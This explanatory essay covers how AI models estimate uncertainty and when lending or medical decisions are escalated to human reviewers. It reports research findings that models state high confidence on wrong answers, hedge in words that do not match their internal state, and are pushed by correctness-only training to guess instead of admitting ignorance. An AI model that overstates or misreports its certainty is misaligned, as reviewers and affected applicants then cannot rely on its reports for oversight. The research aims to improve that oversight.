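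In lending, uncertainty is aleatoric when chance leads one applicant to repay and another with an identical file to default. It is epistemic when an applicant's source of income is rare among past loans. The boundary depends on the information the model is given. If a loan officer learns that an applicant's job is about to end, part of the uncertainty that looked like chance was due to a fact missing from the file.

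A single figure of 60% doesn't show whether the case is ambiguous or the model has no information about that kind of applicant. The officer can weigh up an ambiguous case, but should rely little on the recommendation if the model lacks that information. Clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues tended to want a summary of the options in the first situation and no recommendation in the second.

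### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, so a developer can average the probabilities of the fragments in its answer. This works poorly when the model reasons in writing first. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that the reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time the model gives it, which makes that answer very probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. *EpiCaR* (2026) instead asks the model whether its answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

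*confidence = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")*

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the confidence is 0.75.

A lender that rents its model may not have access to these probabilities, but it can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

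Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Differences in wording complicate the count, since "1961" and "He was born in 1961" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, deals with this as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, using a language model to check whether each implies the other.
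3. Work out each group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate how spread out the shares are:

*semantic entropy = −(sum of share × log share over all groups)*

If ten answers all mean 1961, the entropy is 0. If five mean 1961 and five mean 1962, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Higher entropy means more uncertainty. But a model that has learned a false date and repeats it every time also gets 0, so the method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

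Developers with access to activations can also train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration and ranking

If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bands of similar confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the calibration error.

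Ranking is the separate ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Model A in the table does this on ten cases. Model B is an invented example for contrast.

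| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its six right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence on its four wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 97.4% |
| Calibration error, using a single 90–100% band for B | 0 | 0.374 |
| Ranking score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Model B's confidence is badly calibrated but always lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so an officer with time to check only four files would find all of B's errors by checking the four with the lowest confidence.

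The last row gives the Brier score, a common summary of both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, so the score favours A here, although B would be more useful to the officer. B is also easier to fix, because a lender who had tested it could treat 95% as a warning, while relabelling A's figures would not make them informative.

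In practice, uncertainty estimates are far from perfect at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues found that published ranking scores on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, and semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a ranking score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the right ones.

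### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works even if the model's own scores are badly calibrated. Suppose that a lender wants the set to include what actually happens at least 90% of the time. It treats the loan model's score as a score for default, and 1 minus that as the score for repayment. With invented numbers, the steps are:

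1. Take 99 past loans that the model didn't train on and whose outcomes are known.
2. For each loan, calculate the miss, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave repayment 0.70 and the borrower repaid, the miss is 0.30.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new applicant, keep every outcome whose miss would be 0.65 or less, meaning every outcome with a score of at least 0.35.

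An applicant with a score of 0.80 for default gets a set containing only default, because repayment scores 0.20. If the score is 0.55, the set contains both outcomes, and the officer can see that the model's score doesn't rule out either one.

The guarantee depends on the past and new cases being exchangeable, as if the lender had drawn them all at random from one pool. It is also an average, so the sets could include the actual outcome 95% of the time for most applicants but only 60% of the time for a small group.

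The assumption fails in lending because the lender sees outcomes only for people it lent to, most of whom scored below 0.50. An applicant who scores 0.80 comes from a different pool. For the same reason, the lender can't easily check whether 0.80 means an 80% chance of default. It could find out by approving a small random sample of high-scoring applicants, though it would probably lose money on some of them.

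### How well calibrated are current models?

Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence indicates whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it to three decimal places. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models.

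Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, a task closer to reviewing a loan file. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. In the same confidence range, Claude Fable 5's confidence almost perfectly matched its accuracy when it had only the relevant documents. When it had to find them among many others, its confidence in that range averaged 93.5% and its accuracy was 88.9%.

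Six models took the harder version of the test, and 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller. Under provisional corrected grading, about half of the wrong answers had confidence that high. An officer who checked only the low-confidence answers would still miss many errors.

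Models do worse when they predict whether they will succeed at a difficult task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, analysed ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's attempts at 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved nine conjectures, or 10.3%. Its predictions still had some value, with a ranking score of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

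The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. The model chose the problems and kept only those it predicted it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. But *Blind Spots* (2026) also found overconfidence on command-line tasks that the models hadn't chosen. On one set, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the models lowered their predictions but were still overconfident.

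In a quick experiment in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), however, recent models underestimated their general abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same capability score. This is consistent with the other results, since a model can underrate itself in general and still be too confident about a particular answer.

### What training does to confidence

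Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated internal probabilities after their initial training on text, and that later training makes the models overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a finding that training on human feedback distorts these probabilities. This may be because people prefer decisive answers and give hedged ones lower ratings.

Training for correct answers creates a different incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth more than an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues tested an alternative that also rewards accurate confidence:

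*reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²*

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of 0.27, while stating 60% gives 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. Damani and colleagues proved that the model also has no incentive to choose an answer that is less likely to be right just to make its confidence more accurate.

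Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information to answer.

| Training | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
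| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The error probably fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right after training (63.0% instead of 39.7%), not because its self-knowledge improved. The error of 0.37 equals the share of answers it still got wrong, which is the error it would have if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its ranking score of 0.50 also fits this explanation. The version trained with the combined reward was almost as accurate, at 62.1%.

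*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. Training the model to give correct answers raised its calibration error on competition maths from 0.312 to 0.362. Both experiments used small models, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest ones.

### Unfamiliar cases

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) separated the effect of an unfamiliar language from that of unfamiliar knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before answering trivia questions in English, the same questions translated into the Indian language Marathi, and 201 new Marathi questions about local events.

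| Questions | Calibration error, GPT-5.4 | Calibration error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.071 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| Local events in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.378 |

Translation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and somewhat more for Claude, but both did far worse on questions about local knowledge, where their ranking scores of 0.52 and 0.56 were barely better than guessing. The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap. In a separate analysis of 200 wrong answers, Kale found that the models were most confident when they had invented facts.

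Training a model to judge itself may not solve this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in the training set, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a repeated mistake would still get high confidence. Probes have a similar weakness. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a probe's calibration error was 0.10 on familiar questions and 0.38 on others.

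A lender therefore shouldn't treat a model's high confidence about an applicant with an unusual job as evidence that the model is reliable for such applicants. Counting how many similar people appear in the training data would be a better check.

### Does "I am fairly sure" match the model's internal state?

Stated confidence is a kind of self-explanation, so it may not accurately describe the model's state. This question of fidelity is separate from calibration. "I am certain" may accurately describe the state of a model that would give the same wrong answer every time.

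Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this fidelity:

1. Have the model answer a question, and have a second model rate from 0 to 1 how decisive the wording is.
2. Sample 20 more answers, and take the share that don't contradict the first as the model's internal confidence.
3. Compare the two:

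*faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|*

If a model states an answer flatly (decisiveness 1) and 8 of the 20 other answers contradict it (internal confidence 0.6), the faithfulness is 0.6. The researchers averaged the scores so that each level of internal confidence counted equally, which means a model that is always decisive scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged. Instructions to hedge when unsure helped a little, and the best score was 0.70. Those models are now old, but later work has found the problem persists.

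*MetaFaith* (2025) tested this kind of fidelity more systematically and confirmed that it can diverge from calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) then considered the possibility that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so that a reader could learn what it meant.

One study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, the study calculated a model's average internal confidence when the model used that phrase, then used this average to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 for sentences from the same set of questions and by 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from a different set.

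Most models seemed to keep their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence across tasks, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When unhedged answers were excluded, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A lender who learned what "fairly sure" means on personal loans therefore couldn't assume that it means the same on mortgages.

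Agreement between answers is only an indirect measure of a model's internal state, and the activations may contain better information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that a usable confidence signal already exists inside the model and that training can improve how well the model puts it into words. After such training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers.

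A lender can check a particular statement of confidence from a language model without access to the model's activations. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan and adds "I am fairly sure". The lender could run the same file 20 more times. If 9 of those runs recommended approval, the phrase would have overstated the model's confidence.

### Does reasoning make confidence less accurate?

A model can state its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that these are estimates of different things: whether the model can solve the problem, and whether the answer it has produced is right. One would expect the second to be more accurate, since the model has more to go on. Kale found that it usually was:

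| Model and task | Calibration error, before → after | Ranking score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Kale suggests that the last row shows extended reasoning producing false certainty. That may be right, but Kale also limited each output to 450 tokens (a few hundred words), which may have cut off some of the longer solutions. In *ConfidenceBench*, more reasoning generally went with more accurate confidence. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, although high effort was no better, at 0.121. Neither study isolates the effect of fluent text. A researcher could test this by showing a model its own answer with and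 without the reasoning and asking for its confidence each time.

The evidence on people is also mixed. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy on visual puzzles, yet helped them correct errors on the law school test. A loan officer who reads a coherent argument for refusing a loan could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate. To test this, a lender could plant errors in files, have officers rate their confidence before and after reading the model's reasoning, and check whether their confidence rose on the files they got wrong.

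## When should uncertainty send a decision to a person?

A lender should send a decision to a person when the model is more likely to be wrong than the person, by a margin large enough to justify the cost of the review. The right threshold therefore depends on the reviewer as much as on the model. This rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that wrong predictions are the only risk, but neither assumption is safe in lending.

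### The basic rule

The rule comes from work on machines that read cheques. In 1957 Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation, studied when such a machine should decline to identify a badly printed character, and in 1970 Chow published a simpler treatment. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow gave each outcome a cost and showed that the average cost is lowest if the machine rejects a character whenever its chance of error exceeds this threshold:

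*threshold = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)*

For Chow, a rejection had a fixed cost, such as the cost of a second scan or a manual inspection. But a person who reviews a loan application can also get it wrong, so the cost of a rejection has to include the reviewer's mistakes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a cost of this form, with one part for the expert's errors and a fixed part for the consultation. If a correct decision costs nothing:

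*cost of escalating = reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of a review*

Putting this into Chow's formula gives the rule:

*escalate if: model's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)*

In the invented loan case, an officer signs every refusal. Suppose the lender is considering letting the model refuse some applicants by itself. An error costs 5,000 euros, a review costs 50 euros, and the reviewer errs on 8% of files like this one (all invented figures). If the score of 0.80 is calibrated, the applicant has a 20% chance of repaying, which is also the model's chance of error. The last column shows what happens if automation bias raises the reviewer's error rate to 20%.

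| | Reviewer errs 8% of the time | Reviewer errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 |
| Expected cost without a review | 0.20 × 5,000 = €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Expected cost with a review | 0.08 × 5,000 + 50 = €450 | 0.20 × 5,000 + 50 = €1,050 |
| Result | Escalate | Don't escalate |

A reviewer who always accepted the model's recommendation would make the same mistakes as the model, so the error rate on such files would still be 20%. Each review would cost 50 euros without changing the decision.

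Cutting reviewers' error rate from 20% back to 8% would save 0.12 × 5,000 = 600 euros on each file reviewed. That would pay for a good deal of training, or for having officers record a judgement before they see the score, so the rule isn't a reason to give up on review whenever reviewers are poor.

With a threshold of 0.09, the model would decide alone only when its score was below 0.09 or above 0.91. An officer can use the same rule to decide when to pass a file to a senior reviewer, using their own chance of error instead of the model's.

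### Setting the costs and checking the probabilities

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. In Chow's example, a machine that misreads a four may do less harm by reporting an asterisk than by reporting a nine.

Suppose a default costs the lender 5,000 euros, but refusing someone who would have repaid costs only 1,000 euros in lost profit. Refusing the applicant who scores 0.80 now has an expected cost of 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 euros. A reviewer who errs 8% of the time, on good and bad applicants alike, would cost 0.08 × (0.80 × 5,000 + 0.20 × 1,000) + 50 = 386 euros, so the lender would do better to refuse without a review.

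That calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant. If a wrongful refusal also does 4,000 euros of harm to the applicant, its full cost is again 5,000 euros and the file should go to a person. Whoever sets the costs therefore decides which applicants have their files reviewed by a person. When LaRocco and colleagues asked US clinicians who should set the threshold for an AI system that prescribes drugs, only 5.3% chose the company that built it. No single answer won a majority, but 59.5% in total chose a regulator, an independent board or a body representing several groups.

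A lender that can't agree on the costs could set the amount of review instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that uses limits on rejection rates (how often the model declines to classify a case) and needs no cost figures.

The probabilities are harder to get right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense for a lender, which can check its model's confidence against outcomes for the loans it approves but not for those it refuses.

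The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on. With a threshold of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. The paper uses this to train classifiers that learn the boundary directly, without estimating probabilities. A lender that keeps its existing model could concentrate its checks on scores around 0.91, where a small miscalibration would change who gets a review.

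### Coverage, error and reviewers' time

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides by itself. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces coverage and usually the model's error rate on the cases it still decides, but the people who receive the other cases make mistakes too.

Suppose that a lender has 1,000 applications. The model's chance of error is 2% on 500 of them, 6% on 250, 16% on 150 and 30% on 100. The lender escalates the riskiest files first, and reviewers err on 8% of whatever they receive. With these invented figures and the same costs as before, the results would be:

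| Files escalated | Coverage | Model's error rate on files it keeps | Errors by model and reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.9% | 79 | €395,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 5.4% | 57 | €290,000 |
| 250 | 75% | 3.3% | 45 | €237,500 |
| 500 | 50% | 2.0% | 50 | €275,000 |
| 1,000 | 0% | – | 80 | €450,000 |

Escalating the 250 files above the threshold of 0.09 gives the lowest total cost. Escalating more files improves the model's accuracy on those it still decides, but outcomes for applicants get worse because reviewers take over files on which the model was more accurate than they are. A vendor that advertises only the accuracy of its model's automatic decisions could make the fourth row look better than the third.

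Chow proved in 1970 that the threshold also equals the rate at which additional rejections remove errors. At a threshold of 0.09, rejecting 100 more borderline cases removes about nine of the model's errors, along with 91 cases it had right. The first rejections remove the most errors, so each further reduction in errors requires rejecting more cases.

Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold, without identifying any errors. The method would suit a lender that never learns which refusals were wrong, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. In another paper in Agrawala's collection, Fukunaga and Kessell found that the method underestimated the true error rate when designers estimated the system's parameters from data, as lenders always do.

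If the officers have time for only 100 files, the lender should choose the ones where it expects review to save the most. When every error costs the same and the reviewers are equally good on all files, those are the files on which the model is least certain. When loans differ in size, the lender should multiply the gap between the model's and the reviewer's chances of error by the cost of an error, and rank the files by the result. In the example, each of the next 150 reviews would save 350 euros more than it costs, which is a strong argument for hiring more reviewers.

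Asking the same officers to work faster could undo the benefit. If reviewing 250 files instead of 100 raised their error rate from 8% to more than about 12%, the lender would be better off with 100 careful reviews. The lender therefore has to measure the error rate used in the rule while officers work at their normal pace and with their normal queue.

### Learning when the reviewer is better

Assuming a single error rate for the reviewer is crude, because the rate can vary with the type of case. Suppose an officer errs on 3% of applications from salaried employees but 25% of those from self-employed people. If the model's chance of error is 0.20 for an applicant from each group, the lender should escalate the salaried applicant's case, because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.04, but not the self-employed applicant's, where the threshold is 0.26.

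*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach as learning to defer. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and would normally pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The paper also proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the older approach, which gives every rejection the same penalty, when the reviewer does equally well on every example.

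Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the most accurate policy is to defer a case whenever the expert is more likely than the model to get it right. A lender can also include the cost of the review when deciding whether to defer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and train the model on cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known. The model can then specialise. If the expert already handles one group of cases perfectly, a model with limited capacity does better by concentrating on the others.

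They tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated reviewer based on real people's labels:

| Method | Accuracy of model and reviewer together | Coverage | Model's accuracy on images it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare separate estimates of the model's and the reviewer's confidence | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |
| Learn to defer | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |

The simulated reviewer alone averaged 95.2% accuracy, so comparing confidence did no better than giving every image to the reviewer. Learning to defer did better, but it sent almost half the images to the reviewer, while comparing confidence sent about a fifth. The experiment didn't account for the reviewer's time. A lender would have to account for it in training, or it could end up with a more accurate system but not enough reviewers to run it.

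Deferral can also make a system less fair. In a second experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets that had to be labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.449 when the system deferred to the reviewer by comparing confidence. Adding a fairer reviewer therefore roughly doubled the gap, and their own method did not do significantly better. A lender that tests its model and its officers separately could miss an effect like this, so it should also compare refusal rates across groups for the whole process.

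Madras and colleagues found that a system could become more accurate or fairer by deferring to a decision-maker, even a biased or inconsistent one. They simulated the decision-makers because data on real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. The problem is worse for lenders. To learn where officers outperform the model, a lender needs cases with both an officer's decision and a known outcome, but refused applicants have no outcome. The lender would also have to keep learning as officers joined, left or improved. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the approach to experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert judgements and controlling how much work each expert receives.

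### Evidence from breast screening

The largest trial of AI-guided review took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

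Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI.

The trial is much better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding who reads which scans. The radiologists also saw information from the AI, which may have helped them find cancers. And a person read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to leave low-risk cases to the model.

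The score also measured risk rather than uncertainty. Even a scan that the model was certain showed cancer would get two readers. The difference matters less in screening, because cancer is so rare that most women with the highest score don't have it. The riskiest scans are therefore also the ones on which an automatic "no cancer" would most often be wrong. The difference matters more in lending. A lender that copied the Swedish rule would give more review to an application scored 0.99 than to one scored 0.52, while a rule based on uncertainty would do the opposite.

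CoDoC, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is closer to learning to defer. It uses past cases, each with an existing diagnostic model's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, to learn at which scores the clinician is more reliable than the model. On UK breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers calculated these results from old records, in which the clinicians didn't know that an AI system would be choosing their cases. Clinicians who receive only the hard cases may perform better or worse.

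### Sending part of a case

A reviewer may not need to assess a whole file. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a case to send to a person, using 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a rule chose a few aspects for human judgement. It favoured those with a high value of:

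*value of asking = how strongly the remaining human judgement predicts the outcome × how much of that judgement the AI score fails to predict*

The formula doesn't include the size of the disagreement between person and model. If the AI always scores originality two points too high, a statistical correction can fix that without a person's input. Choosing the two aspects with the largest expected disagreement did clearly worse than using the formula.

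A statistical model using only GPT-5-mini's scores predicted reviewers' average rating with an average error of about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on originality, significance, and whether the evidence supported the claims reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten aspects. The rule for selecting which aspects people should judge chose the same three for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well.

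These figures are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract judgements about individual aspects from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers for them, and took the ratings to be predicted from the same reviews. When they took the judgements from one reviewer and the ratings from the others, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. They make no claim about time saved, since someone still has to read the paper.

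The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a protected list of such factors that a person always checks. A lender that used past decisions to choose what officers should examine would have the same problem. If officers had rarely written about neighbourhoods, the rule would assign little value to having them check whether a refusal depended on one.

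### What the reviewer should see

The reason for escalating a case may affect what the reviewer should see. LaRocco and colleagues propose showing the rival options when a case is ambiguous. When the model lacks relevant knowledge, they propose showing only the clinical data, because automation bias could be most harmful in those cases.

Their survey of 136 US clinicians only partly supports this. For an ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. For a case unlike the model's training data, 36.9% still wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation, a large increase but not a majority.

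The clinicians also cared about calibration. They rated the safety of two systems against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. The system with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so they evidently thought unreliable escalation was less safe than none. About two-thirds would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation, and few supported autonomous prescribing in any form.

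The survey measured preferences, mostly within one university hospital system, and clinicians may prefer a display that doesn't help them. The proposal also depends on a system that can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, which current confidence figures don't do. A lender could test the proposal by giving officers the same escalated files with the recommendation, the options or neither, and counting errors. If hiding the 0.80 kept an officer's error rate at 8% instead of 20%, it would change which files were worth escalating.

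### What uncertainty misses

An uncertainty threshold can't catch an error that the model makes confidently. Many of the wrong answers in Sánchez's test on financial documents were confident errors. If a loan model gave a 0.97 probability of default to an applicant who would certainly repay, no uncertainty rule would send the file to a person.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from the more demanding task of detecting errors in the system's output. A confidence threshold triggers a handover, but nobody sees the cases that aren't handed over, so nobody checks them for errors.

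In the invented loan case, a lender with a biased reviewer and a threshold of 0.21 wouldn't escalate the refusal at 0.80. Without the postcode, the score would be 0.45 and the model would recommend approval. If that score were also calibrated, the approval would have a 45% chance of being wrong, far above either threshold. The postcode therefore reversed the recommendation and also raised the model's confidence enough to avoid a review.

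Better calibration wouldn't help, because the 0.80 estimate may already be accurate if postcodes predict default. The escalation rule counts only wrong predictions as errors, so relying on an improper reason doesn't count as one.

### Other reasons to escalate

The rule already takes stakes into account, but only up to a point. If an error costs 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, the threshold falls from 0.09 to 0.081. However high the stakes, it never falls below the reviewer's own error rate of 0.08, because a less accurate reviewer would add errors. Larger stakes are a reason to pay for a better review. Suppose that a panel of senior officers costs 500 euros and errs 3% of the time, and that the model's chance of error is 6%:

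| Cost of an error | Model alone | One reviewer | Senior panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €300 | €450 | €650 |
| €50,000 | €3,000 | €4,050 | €2,000 |

The lender should leave the small loan to the model and send the large one straight to the panel. An ordinary review is the worst choice for the large loan, although many organisations would require one.

Unfamiliar cases need an escalation trigger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, because confidence is least reliable there. Chow's rule assumes the designer knows how likely each kind of input is under each answer, so it rejects an input only when two answers are both plausible. An applicant with an unusual source of income may fit the pattern for neither answer and still get a score of 0.95. The lender could escalate any application with fewer than, say, 50 similar cases in the training data, whatever its score. It would have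 to decide what counts as similar and check that officers do better than the model on these applications.

A failed fidelity test is a third trigger. The lender could rerun every application without the postcode, at almost no cost, and escalate whenever the recommendation changed. This would catch the refusal at 0.80 under either threshold. The officer must then see the test result, because the original screen gives no reason to object. If a large share of refusals fail the test, the lender should withdraw the model, because sending thousands of such files to officers would use up their time on a fault that developers ought to fix.

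All these triggers are designed to detect problems that somebody has anticipated. Random audits can find others because they give every automatic decision some chance of a full review. Tan and colleagues recommend them for this reason, and note that a model's errors, unlike a person's occasional slips, tend to recur across many cases. If 5% of a lender's confident refusals had a particular fault, a random sample of 60 of those refusals would include at least one faulty one about 95% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the fault, which is more likely if the audit includes reruns with changed details and the reviewer judges the file before seeing the model's score.

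The audit should cover confident approvals as well as refusals, and the lender should keep its results separate from those of escalated files. Escalated files are harder than average, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate for decisions the model makes alone. A random sample also gives the lender an independent estimate of the model's chance of error, which it needs to set the threshold.
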